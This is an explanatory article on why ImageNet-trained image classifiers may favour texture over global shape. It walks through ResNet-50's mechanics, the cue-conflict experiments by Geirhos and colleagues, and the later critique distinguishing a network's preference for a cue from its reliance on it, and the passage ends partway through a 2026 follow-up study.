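# Why image classifiers can ignore global structure: texture, colour and animals with extra legs

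## How an image classifier turns pixels into a label

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows, chosen from a fixed list. The most studied kind is the convolutional network, a neural network in which each layer applies the same small filters at every position of its input. Such a network can label a dog correctly without using the arrangement of its body parts, because fur, colour or the curve of an ear may be enough. If someone edits two extra legs into the photograph, the network may return the same label, possibly with more confidence than before. Since about 2018, researchers have argued over how much of an object's overall structure these networks ignore, and whether they ignore it because they cannot represent it or because they can classify images accurately without it.

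That argument is hard to follow without knowing some of how a network works, so this section traces one photograph through a network. Suppose the photograph shows a golden retriever standing on a lawn, seen from the side.

### ImageNet and ResNet-50

Most of these networks learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers gathered with search engines and filed under nouns from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The full collection holds about 14 million pictures, but in papers about classifiers "ImageNet" usually means a smaller set made for an annual competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. This set has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training photographs, each with exactly one label. Paid workers saw each candidate picture next to a definition of the class and voted on whether the picture contained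 an example of that class. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

The labels are reliable but carry very little information. A label does not record how many legs are visible or where the head is, and the workers were encouraged to accept an object even when it was partly hidden. Of the 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds, which differ in coat, colour and ears but not in number of legs.

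Researchers usually test ResNet-50, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) at Microsoft Research introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. It has 50 layers of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its "shortcut connections" add the input of each small block of layers to the block's output, so the block only has to learn a correction. These connections made very deep networks much easier to train. Training starts from random weights. After each batch of 256 photographs, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the correct labels. In the paper, training ran for up to 600,000 batches, or about 120 passes through ImageNet.

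### Filters, layers and receptive fields

The photograph of the retriever enters ResNet-50 as a square of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all. The first layer has 64 filters, each a grid of weights 7 pixels wide and 7 high. The network lays a filter over one patch of the photograph, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats this. The operation is called convolution. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives a large sum where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, for instance where the dog's pale chest stands against a hedge. The network sets negative results to zero, which leaves one 112 by 112 map for each filter. The map for this filter shows where that kind of edge occurs in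 the picture.

Later layers apply filters to the maps instead of the pixels, so they can respond to combinations such as two edges that meet in a corner or many short parallel lines that look like hair. The maps shrink from 112 positions across to 56, 28, 14 and 7, while their number grows to 2,048. A filter has the same weights at every position, so one that responds to golden fur responds to it on the flank, on the tail, or on a rug.

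The part of the image that can influence one unit (one number in one map) is that unit's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width in pixels:

r = 1 + sum over layers of (filter width − 1) × (product of the step sizes of all earlier layers)

In the first layer of ResNet-50, this gives a field 7 pixels wide. The next operation keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, and because the first layer moved in steps of two, the field widens by 2 × 2, to 11. The next 3-by-3 filter adds 2 × 4, bringing it to 19, about enough to cover the retriever's eye. By the last layer the field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the photograph, so every unit there could in principle depend on the entire dog.

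Pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the unit much more than pixels near the edge, because they reach it by many more paths through the layers. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that in simplified networks this influence falls off like a bell curve. In these networks, the region with any real influence, called the effective receptive field, widens only with the square root of the number of layers, while the nominal field widens in proportion to the number of layers. They also measured a network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel. Its nominal field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 after. These measurements are not of ResNet-50 classifying dogs, but a nominal field of 483 pixels is still no evidence that a network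 uses that full width.

### Pooling, logits and confidence

After the last convolution, the photograph has become a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each of its 49 positions. ResNet-50 then averages each of the 2,048 maps over the 49 positions. This step, called average pooling, leaves a list of 2,048 numbers with no spatial positions. A strong response at the top left raises a map's average exactly as much as the same response at the bottom right. If one of the maps responds to furry legs, more legs in the picture will tend to raise its average, even when the animal already has four.

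Information about how parts are arranged can survive averaging, but only if an earlier layer has encoded it. For example, a map that responds to a head in front of shoulders still carries information about that arrangement after its values are averaged. Whether training produces such maps for whole animals is an empirical question.

The final layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 scores, one per class. Each score is a weighted sum:

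z_c = b_c + sum over features d of w_cd × a_d

Here a_d is the average of map d, w_cd is the weight that connects it to class c, and b_c is a constant for that class. The score z_c is the logit. It can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities the network applies the softmax formula:

p_c = exp(z_c) / sum_k exp(z_k)

The result p_c is the confidence in class c. Suppose there were only three classes and the retriever's photograph produced logits of 4 for golden retriever, 2 for Labrador retriever and 1 for tabby cat. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. Dividing each by the sum gives confidences of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

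If an edit to the picture raises the golden retriever logit from 4 to 5, confidence in that label rises to 93.6%. Confidence rises by the same amount if the edit instead leaves that logit at 4 and lowers the Labrador logit from 2 to 0. An edit can therefore make a network more confident of "golden retriever" without adding anything that counts towards golden retrievers, by lowering the logit of the nearest rival. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three would leave the confidences unchanged. Because the confidences always sum to one, a standard classifier cannot output "none of these" or "this is a dog, but there is something wrong with it".

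Real outputs look much the same. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNN stands for convolutional neural network), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) give ResNet-50's output for an ordinary photograph of a cat: 71.1% tabby cat, 17.3% grey fox, 3.3% Siamese cat. By the softmax formula, the tabby and fox logits differ by only about 1.4.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and tags each with a learned code for its position. An operation called self-attention then lets every patch exchange information with every other, starting in the first layer. Apart from the cutting, almost nothing in the design specifies which patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn this from the training pictures.

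A vision-language model connects pictures with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* by Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images with their captions, so its user can write any list of class names instead of using a fixed one. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes vision-language models that answer questions. In these models, an image encoder (usually a vision transformer) passes its output through a small connecting network to a language model, which writes the answer.

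### Texture, colour, local shape and global structure

The photograph of the retriever contains several kinds of evidence that a classifier can use. The table gives a working definition of each, using the same dog. The edits come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025).

| Cue | On the retriever | Edit that changes it | What mostly survives |
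|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | The repeating pattern of hair in the coat, still recognisable when its pieces move about | Smooth away fine detail but keep strong edges (a bilateral filter) | Colour, parts and their arrangement |
| Colour | The gold of the coat, the green of the lawn | Convert to greyscale | Everything else |
| Local shape | The curve of an ear, the form of a paw | Cut into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffle the squares | Texture and colour |
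| Global structure | One head, one tail, four legs, and where each of them sits | Cut into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffle the squares | Texture, colour, many of the small parts |

In a 224-pixel picture, the squares of the 3-by-3 grid are about 75 pixels wide, wide enough for a whole paw or ear. The squares of the 6-by-6 grid are about 37 pixels wide and cut through most such parts.

None of these edits isolates a single feature perfectly. Burgert and colleagues tested some of them on 800 ImageNet photographs, measuring texture by fine detail and shape by edge agreement. The bilateral filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape. An ordinary blur left less texture (35%) but also less shape (66%). The 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of the shape and all of the texture, though the texture figure is almost guaranteed when an edit only moves pixels around. The shuffles also add straight seams that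 were not in the original photograph. The finer shuffle destroys global structure as well as local shape, so its effect on local shape can only be seen by comparing it with the coarser one. Pasting a copy of the retriever's own foreleg under its belly is a neater way to change global structure alone, because the same kind of fur, colour and paw is already in the picture and only the number and arrangement of the parts are new.

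Texture and local shape differ in scale, and papers draw the line between them in different places. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any region whose statistics stay the same throughout. By that definition, one bottle is an object, but a picture packed with bottles is a texture, even though each bottle still has a shape. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine for *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale." Some of the later disagreement between papers about what networks rely on stems from where they draw this line.

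### Edges, parts and whole objects

For years the standard account of convolutional networks was that early layers detect edges, middle layers assemble edges into parts such as ears and wheels, and late layers assemble parts into dogs and cars. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis and cite a 2015 article by Yann LeCun and colleagues as a well-known statement of it. The architecture naturally suggests this account, since receptive fields grow layer by layer until they cover the object.

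*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives direct evidence for part of this process. It examined individual units and the weights between them in InceptionV1, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Some units responded to curves in a particular orientation and were built from simpler line and curve units in the layer before. In later layers, units for dog heads were built from units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. One set of units responded to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, and each set suppressed the other before a later layer merged them. A unit for "head with neck" responded only when the head was on the correct side of the neck.

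Olah and colleagues had thought it quite possible that they would find a cruder unit, one that responds to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. So convolutional networks can learn arrangement, at least across a head and a neck, but how much it matters for the final label is less clear. Their paper notes that eyes or fur can also influence the later head units more directly, without passing through the left and right pathways. Nothing in this circuit concerns the number of legs. Olah and colleagues also point out that researchers lack good language for the difference between a detector of dogs and a detector of some texture that nearly always comes with dogs. Geirhos and colleagues tested the standard account as a whole and found that networks mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape.

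### Why a correct label does not reveal the cue

Ordinary test photographs cannot show which cues a classifier uses. The retriever has golden fur, a retriever's ears, a dog's outline and four legs, and these go together in nearly every photograph of a retriever. A classifier that checks only the coat and one that checks the whole body plan would both name this dog correctly. Training would make the same tiny adjustment to both, because it compares only the output with the label. New test images from the same kind of search would not help, because the cues go together there too. The two classifiers would give different answers only on a picture in which the coat and the body plan conflict, which somebody has to make.

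*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests models on pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair consist of the same sixteen square patches, arranged to depict, say, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit only if it names both, which it can't do from the patches alone. Two vision transformers of the same design had almost equal accuracy on ImageNet but very different scores on the pairs. The one that had learned from class labels scored 76.35% on ImageNet and got 23.61% of the pairs right. The one that had learned to match images with text scored 74.96% on ImageNet and got 77.78% of the pairs right.

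## The test that set texture against shape

Geirhos and colleagues developed their test after an earlier study of image noise. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and tested it on photographs with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, but the network's accuracy fell to chance. Robert Geirhos, then a graduate student at the University of Tübingen, told Quanta Magazine that an object's shape survives a lot of noise, while the local structure of the picture breaks up almost at once. A network that identified objects by texture would therefore fail in this way. To check, the group needed pictures whose texture and shape belong to different classes. They presented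 the results in May 2019 at the International Conference on Learning Representations.

### A cat with elephant skin

The paper's best-known picture has the shape of a cat and the cracked grey skin of an elephant. People see a cat, but Geirhos and colleagues report that ResNet-50 gave it a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, 26.4% an indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% a black swan.

The group also ran the two source pictures through the network. It classified the ordinary photograph of the cat as a tabby. For a close-up of elephant skin, with no animal outline in it, it gave probabilities of 81.4% for Indian elephant, 10.3% for indri (a lemur) and 8.2% for black swan. The combined picture had the same top three classes in the same order. Adding the cat's shape lowered the probability of Indian elephant by 17.5 percentage points and raised those of indri and black swan by the same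 total. In the combined picture, the other 997 classes, including every kind of cat, shared about 0.1%. By the softmax formula, the logit for Indian elephant must have been more than 5 above the logit for tabby cat.

### How style transfer makes the picture

The group made these pictures with neural style transfer, a method that Gatys and colleagues introduced in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015) to redo photographs in the style of a painting. It uses a trained convolutional network to measure two pictures, one for content (the cat) and one for style (the elephant skin).

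The program first runs the cat through the network and stores the resulting feature maps, position by position. It then runs the elephant skin through and computes a Gram matrix for each of several layers. This is a table with one entry for every pair of maps:

G_ij = sum over positions k of F_ik × F_jk

Here F_ik is the value of map i at position k. The entry is large when two features tend to occur in the same places. Suppose a map for grey patches has the values 1, 0, 1 at three positions, and a map for fine cracks has the same values. Their entry is 1×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 2. If the only crack were at the middle position, the entry would be 0. Rearranging the positions in the same way in both maps doesn't change the entry, because the sum runs over all positions. The Gram matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where in the picture they occur, which makes it a reasonable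 description of a texture.

Finally, the program starts from an image of pure noise and adjusts its pixels, step by step, to reduce a weighted sum:

L_total = α × L_content + β × L_style

L_content is the squared difference between the new picture's feature maps and the cat's. L_style is the squared difference between the new picture's Gram matrices and those of the elephant skin. The weights α and β set the balance between the two. The resulting picture keeps the cat's contours roughly in place and fills them with elephant skin.

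### The pictures and the 16 categories

For content, Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories. Five categories are animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and the other six are chair, bottle, clock, knife, oven and keyboard. For style, they collected 48 textures, three per category. An animal's texture was usually a close-up of its skin or fur. The texture for an object such as a clock was a picture filled with clocks. The group replaced any photograph or texture that any of its four networks misclassified, so that each cue was recognisable by itself before the group combined conflicting cues.

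The test paired each of 16 shape categories with each of 16 texture categories in five pictures, for a total of 1,280. The analysis excluded the 80 pictures in which the two categories were the same, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, leaving 1,200 in which shape and texture conflicted.

The four networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and published between 2012 and 2015. (GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network in which Olah and colleagues found units for dog heads.) Their 1,000 labels are too specific for a comparison with people, who say "dog" rather than "German shepherd". *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, a 2017 paper from the same group, had already grouped the labels into broader categories. It took everyday categories from MS COCO, another image collection, and used WordNet to find which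 ImageNet labels are kinds of dog, boat and so on. According to *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), 227 of the 1,000 labels fall under the 16 categories. The rest are ignored, so the 26.4% for indri in the cat picture would not be counted.

The group's papers describe different rules for turning the 227 probabilities into one answer. The 2017 paper chose the category of the most probable label. The 2018 noise study added the probabilities within each category, and the 2021 paper averaged them. The choice can matter because ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog. If a network gave 1% to each of 30 breeds and 20% to Indian elephant, adding would produce "dog", while the other two rules would produce "elephant".

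### How people answered

Ten people aged 20 to 29 took the main test, in a dark cabin with their chins on a rest. Each trial began with a small square to look at for 300 milliseconds. The picture then appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise for another 200. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. Going through all 1,280 pictures took 47 minutes.

The short glimpse and the noise were meant to make the comparison fairer. In a standard convolutional network, signals travel only from the pixels towards the label. In the brain, later visual areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and a noise mask limits this feedback as much as an experiment can.

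Participants first practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep after each mistake. The test instructions favoured neither texture nor shape. They told participants to click the category they saw and to guess if unsure, and added that "there is no right or wrong answer".

### The shape-bias score

The group summarised the answers in one number:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

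N_shape is the number of answers that match the picture's shape, and N_texture is the number that match its texture. For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" adds one to N_shape and "elephant" adds one to N_texture. "Bear" adds to neither, so it doesn't affect the score.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet had 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. All four networks therefore followed texture more often than shape, though AlexNet did so only narrowly.

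Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, and there are many of them. Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote that many of the pictures seemed hard for people and networks alike. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the full breakdown for networks that they trained themselves and tested on the same 1,200 pictures. Their ResNet-50 matched the shape on 11.7% of the pictures (about 140) and the texture on 48.4% (about 580). It matched neither on the remaining 480 or so. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%, which is a share of the roughly 720 pictures where it matched the shape or the texture, not of all 1,200.

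Their AlexNet scored 28.2%, well below the 42.9% of the AlexNet in the original test, so the score evidently depends on how each copy of a network was trained as well as on its design. The preference for texture over shape is more consistent. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar preference in three other ImageNet networks (one very deep, one very wide and one heavily compressed) and in a network trained on a different photograph collection, Open Images.

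In a control experiment, ten new participants who were told to ignore texture and click the shape answered almost exactly like those given neutral instructions. Another ten, told to ignore shape and click the texture, still gave a substantial share of shape answers and took longer, with a median response time of 942 milliseconds against 828 with neutral instructions. So people's high shape score was not just due to how they interpreted the question.

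In a last control, the group made pictures without style transfer by laying silhouettes as stencils over texture photographs, so that a cat-shaped hole showed elephant skin. As before, the 32 people who saw these pictures favoured shape. The networks still leaned towards texture, but less than in the main test, so part of the effect in that test comes from how its pictures were made. The group considered the stencil pictures harder to interpret because they separate shape and texture less cleanly.

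Later networks tend to have a higher shape bias than these four. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) covers more than 600 models and finds that shape bias generally rises with accuracy on ImageNet. The original four did not follow this trend, since AlexNet was the least accurate of them but had the highest shape bias.

### Greyscale, silhouettes, edges and pure textures

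Before mixing the cues, Geirhos and colleagues tested them more or less separately. They converted the 160 object photographs to greyscale, filled in the objects with solid black to make silhouettes, and ran an edge detector over them to make line drawings. They tested the 48 textures separately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers they reported; guessing among 16 categories would give about 6%.

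| Pictures | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Greyscale | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Silhouettes | 44 | 49 | 48 | 54 | 75 |
| Edge drawings | 40 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 87 |
| Pure textures | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The networks' perfect scores in the first and last rows mean little, because the group had excluded every photograph and texture that a network got wrong. The group did not do the same for the human participants, so their 90% on textures is not evidence that networks recognise textures better than people do.

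In the greyscale row, removing colour lowered the networks' accuracy by at most three points, so they didn't need colour to recognise these objects on white backgrounds.

The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, which keep the outline and remove nearly all the texture. This does not prove that the networks depend on texture, because their rankings differed between the two kinds of image. ResNet-50 was the best of the four on silhouettes and the worst on edge drawings, and AlexNet was the reverse. Something besides missing texture must have affected the results. Geirhos and colleagues point to a likely cause, which is that networks generally do badly on pictures unlike those they learned from. These networks had learned from photographs, which look very different from thin black lines on white.

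This is why the group put most weight on the cue-conflict pictures. They are strange, but they are textured all over, as photographs are, and they contain both cues. A network may fail on an edge drawing just because the drawing is unfamiliar, whereas one that labels a cat-shaped picture with elephant-skin texture "elephant" has responded to a cue that is in the picture.

### What the group concluded

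Geirhos and colleagues contrasted their result with the shape hypothesis, the standard account in which networks combine edges into parts and parts into objects. They proposed a "texture hypothesis" instead, in which textures matter more than global shapes for object recognition in convolutional networks. They concluded that machine recognition "overly relies on object textures". They suspected that networks were taking a shortcut, because if texture is enough to classify ImageNet, training gives a network little reason to learn anything else. When they retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape bias rose to 81%, and they inferred that the preference for texture came from the training pictures rather than the architecture.

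When style transfer combined the texture of one category with the shape of another, these four networks gave the texture's label more often than the shape's. This result alone shows only that they preferred texture when the two cues disagreed. In an ordinary photograph the cues agree, and the same networks may still use shape there. Burgert and colleagues later objected to inferring reliance on a cue from this kind of forced choice.

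The data also don't support the word "global". The group defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's form, including those inside the outline. A network could therefore answer "cat" from one pointed ear, without detecting a whole cat. Every object in the 1,280 pictures had its usual parts in their usual places, so the test could not show whether a network would detect a fifth leg on a cat with either fur or elephant skin.

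### Earlier evidence for a preference for shape

Two earlier studies had seemed to show that convolutional networks treat shape much as people do.

*Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) tested three networks, including GoogLeNet, on drawings of 61 common objects. The networks named about 80 to 90% of the coloured drawings correctly. Their accuracy fell by about 15 points on greyscale versions and by about 30 more on solid black silhouettes, to roughly 40%. People also did much worse on silhouettes than on colour drawings, but they still beat the networks by about 20 points, even though they chose among 657 names and the networks among only 61.

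In another experiment, Kubilius and colleagues used nine invented shapes, made up of tall, square and wide versions of a spiky, a smooth and a cube-like form. Two tall shapes overlap in more pixels than two spiky ones, but people judge the spiky ones to be more alike. The deep networks' outputs mostly grouped the shapes as people did. Kubilius and colleagues concluded that networks trained only to name objects also learn a human-like sense of shape.

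The silhouette results in the two papers hardly conflict. Networks got roughly 40% right in one and 44 to 54% in the other, and people scored some 20 to 30 points higher. Kubilius and colleagues were impressed that networks trained on photographs could name black shapes at all, while Geirhos and colleagues stressed the gap to people. When a network called the silhouette of a bee a grasshopper, Kubilius and colleagues also took the mistake as support for the idea that networks decide mainly by shape. But none of their experiments set texture against shape, and a silhouette contains only shape, so the mistake cannot show what the network would have used if fur or scales had been available.

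The second study, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), set shape against colour rather than texture. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues borrowed their method from research on how children learn words. A child who hears a new name for an object tends to extend it to things of the same shape rather than the same colour, size or texture. Psychologists call this the shape bias, which is the source of the term in the later texture test.

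Ritter and colleagues at DeepMind arranged pictures in threes. One triple had a silver tuning fork as the target, a black tuning fork as the shape match and a silver guitar capo as the colour match. They ran each picture through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and took the numbers that feed its final layer. They counted a choice of shape when the target's numbers were closer to the shape match's than to the colour match's. This happened in 68% of the triples made from psychologists' test objects and 97% of those made from pictures found on the web.

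So a network can favour shape over colour and still favour texture over shape. The greyscale results fit this order, since removing colour from the object photographs did almost no harm. Texture was not a separate option in the triples. The two forks also share small details, such as the ends of the prongs, so even a choice of "shape" may not depend on the whole outline. Ritter and colleagues compared the network's internal numbers, whereas Geirhos and colleagues used its final labels, so the two percentages measure different things despite having the same name.

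Ritter and colleagues also trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but their preference for shape varied, with a mean of 63% and a standard deviation of 5 points on the psychologists' objects. Copies with a stronger preference for shape were not detectably more accurate. The preference also rose and fell within a single copy during training.

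Before the texture test, *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) had questioned whether networks favour shape by design. It tested them on negatives, which swap light and dark but leave every contour in place. A network that went by shape alone should classify a negative as well as the original. In one experiment, a network trained on ordinary pictures got 79.7% of ordinary test pictures right but only 38.7% of the negatives. Another, trained on both kinds, got about 78% of each right. A third was trained to give negatives a different label from the originals, which it could not do by shape alone, and it reached about 75% accuracy.

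## What the texture-shape test measures: preference, reliance and ability

A shape-bias score measures a network's preference, which is the cue it follows when texture and shape disagree. Reliance is how far the network's accuracy falls when an edit removes one cue. Ability is whether it can tell classes apart using only one cue. A network's score on one of these does not determine its score on the others, so a low shape-bias score does not show that the network needs texture or that it cannot recognise shapes.

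Two networks can have the same shape bias but very different abilities. Suppose each sees 100 cue-conflict pictures. Network A gives 20 answers that match the shape and 60 that match the texture, while network B gives 2 and 6. Their shape biases are 20 / (20 + 60) and 2 / (2 + 6), so both score 25%. But network A recognises one of the two cues in 80 pictures and network B in only 8. The score can also rise without any gain in ability. If network A's texture answers fell from 60 to 20 and its shape answers stayed at 20, its shape bias would double to 50%.

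A network can also be good at classifying by one cue but usually use another. Hermann and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on pictures with conflicting shape and texture learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Networks trained on ImageNet nevertheless usually classified by texture.

A network can prefer texture to shape without relying on texture, if either cue is enough to identify the object. For example, a network that can identify a retriever from its coat or its outline alone loses no accuracy when the hair is smoothed away or when the outline is scrambled, so it relies on neither cue. Yet it may classify the image as an elephant every time the retriever's outline is filled with elephant skin. Another network might need both cues to identify anything. It would lose all its accuracy under either edit, whichever cue it followed when the two conflicted.

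### The argument against a texture bias

Burgert and colleagues built their paper for NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, on the difference between preference and reliance. Their case against the cue-conflict test has four premises:

1. A cue can win a conflict because it is more conspicuous in those particular pictures. The network may not depend on it in ordinary photographs.
2. The "texture" in the pictures is not only texture. Style transfer also brings over colours and pieces of shape, such as bits of contour and silhouette.
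3. Style transfer fills the background with texture as well as the object, so the texture class gets more of the picture than the shape class.
4. People answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They conclude that the test cannot show that networks rely on texture, and that it may exaggerate the difference between networks and people.

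The point about conspicuous cues is logically sound, and the original paper did blur the distinction between preference and reliance. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that people and networks had to classify the cue-conflict pictures by the features "that they most rely on", but the experiment measured only which cue their answers matched.

The point about impure textures is also right. One example that Burgert and colleagues reproduce combines a boat's shape with a chair texture. A network that classifies this image as a chair may be responding to wood colour, the curve of a chair back or a repeated surface pattern, and all three count as texture in the score.

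The background matters because ResNet-50 uses average pooling, which gives equal weight to all 49 positions in its final 7-by-7 grid. A cat might cover 20 of them. If elephant skin fills the whole picture, all 49 positions can contribute to "elephant", while only those near the cat's contours contribute much to "cat". The networks' preference for texture was weaker but still present in the original paper's stencil pictures, which confined the texture to the object, so the filled background probably inflates the effect but doesn't create it.

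The icons are the weakest of the four. Only people saw them, so the icons could have raised only the human score. People told to click the texture still often chose the shape, but they clicked the same icons, so this control does not rule out an effect from the icons.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead left the cues in agreement, weakened one at a time, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the photographs unedited and after each of the four edits described earlier: the 3-by-3 shuffle for global structure, the 6-by-6 shuffle for local shape, the bilateral filter for texture, and greyscale for colour.

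Each person saw only one version of any photograph, for the same brief time as in the original test. This time they chose from an alphabetical grid of category names without icons, and could also click "not clear". For the networks, the group added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels within each category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total was above 50%.

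The table gives the accuracy that remained after each edit, as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| Viewer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
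| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

MobileNetV3 is a small convolutional network designed for phones, and ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers. The "modern" ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the basic one, but it was trained for much longer on heavily altered pictures, including blends of two photographs and photographs with rectangles erased.

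The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture and nearly three quarters when the finer shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The modern ResNet-50 kept more than twice as much accuracy under the finer shuffle, so the architecture alone cannot explain the basic network's weakness. The group notes that erasing parts of training pictures resembles the test's shuffles, so some of that gain may just be familiarity.

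The ranking stayed the same when the group accepted the most probable category without requiring its probability to reach 50%. Scored this way, the basic ResNet-50 got 88% after the coarse shuffle, 36% after the fine one and 84% after the texture filter.

The seams between shuffled squares are a more serious problem. To measure their effect, the group copied thin strips along the seams of a shuffled picture and laid them over the unshuffled original. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet-50's score fell to 54% with these lines alone and to 7% with the full shuffle. The lines therefore accounted for roughly half the drop, though they also interrupt some contours. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% with the lines and 35% with the shuffle. Local shape clearly matters to both networks, but less to the basic ResNet-50 than its score on shuffled pictures suggests.

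The choice of photographs could matter too. For most categories, the group picked those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. These photographs may contain several strong cues, which would make them easier to classify correctly when any one cue is removed.

### Animals, tissue samples and satellite pictures

Sorting images into sixteen broad categories is easy, because a network can separate dogs from trucks without much detail. Burgert and colleagues also looked at all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where a class kept on average 62% of its accuracy after the texture filter and 24% after the 6-by-6 shuffle. The shuffle reduced accuracy more than the filter in 88% of classes. The exceptions make sense. Zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape, and the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a breed with a wavy coat, was among those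 that depended unusually strongly on texture.

The group trained or fine-tuned ResNet-50 on 15 collections of images from three fields. On everyday photographs, including collections of flowers and of cats and dogs, shuffling reduced performance the most and the texture filter reduced it little. When the group removed two cues together, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and almost failed with only colour.

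On most of the medical image collections, by contrast, which included skin lesions, blood cells and stained tissue, converting to greyscale substantially reduced performance. (The chest X-rays were already grey.) The texture filter reduced performance far more on aerial and satellite images than on photographs, and greyscale also reduced it. Many of the classes in these images, such as farmland or housing, look like textures from above.

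The architecture was the same throughout, so what a network relies on depends heavily on what it has to classify. It also depends on earlier training. Networks trained on ImageNet before satellite images lost up to 20% less performance under the texture and colour edits than networks that started from random weights.

### Did the filters do equal damage?

Comparing how much performance a network loses under two filters is fair only if both filters remove a similar amount of useful information. By the group's own measures, the 6-by-6 shuffle removed much more of the shape than the bilateral filter removed of the texture. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose more performance under the shuffle.

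Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described every picture by hand-designed measurements of detail at several scales and positions, without using a neural network. From the clean photographs they worked out which combinations of these measurements best separate the 16 categories. They then calculated a ratio J for the clean pictures and for each set of edited ones:

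J = spread between the category averages / spread within the categories

A high J means that the categories form tight, well-separated clusters. The damage done by an edit, which Jiang and colleagues call the Semantic Degradation Index, is

SDI = 1 − J_edited / J_clean

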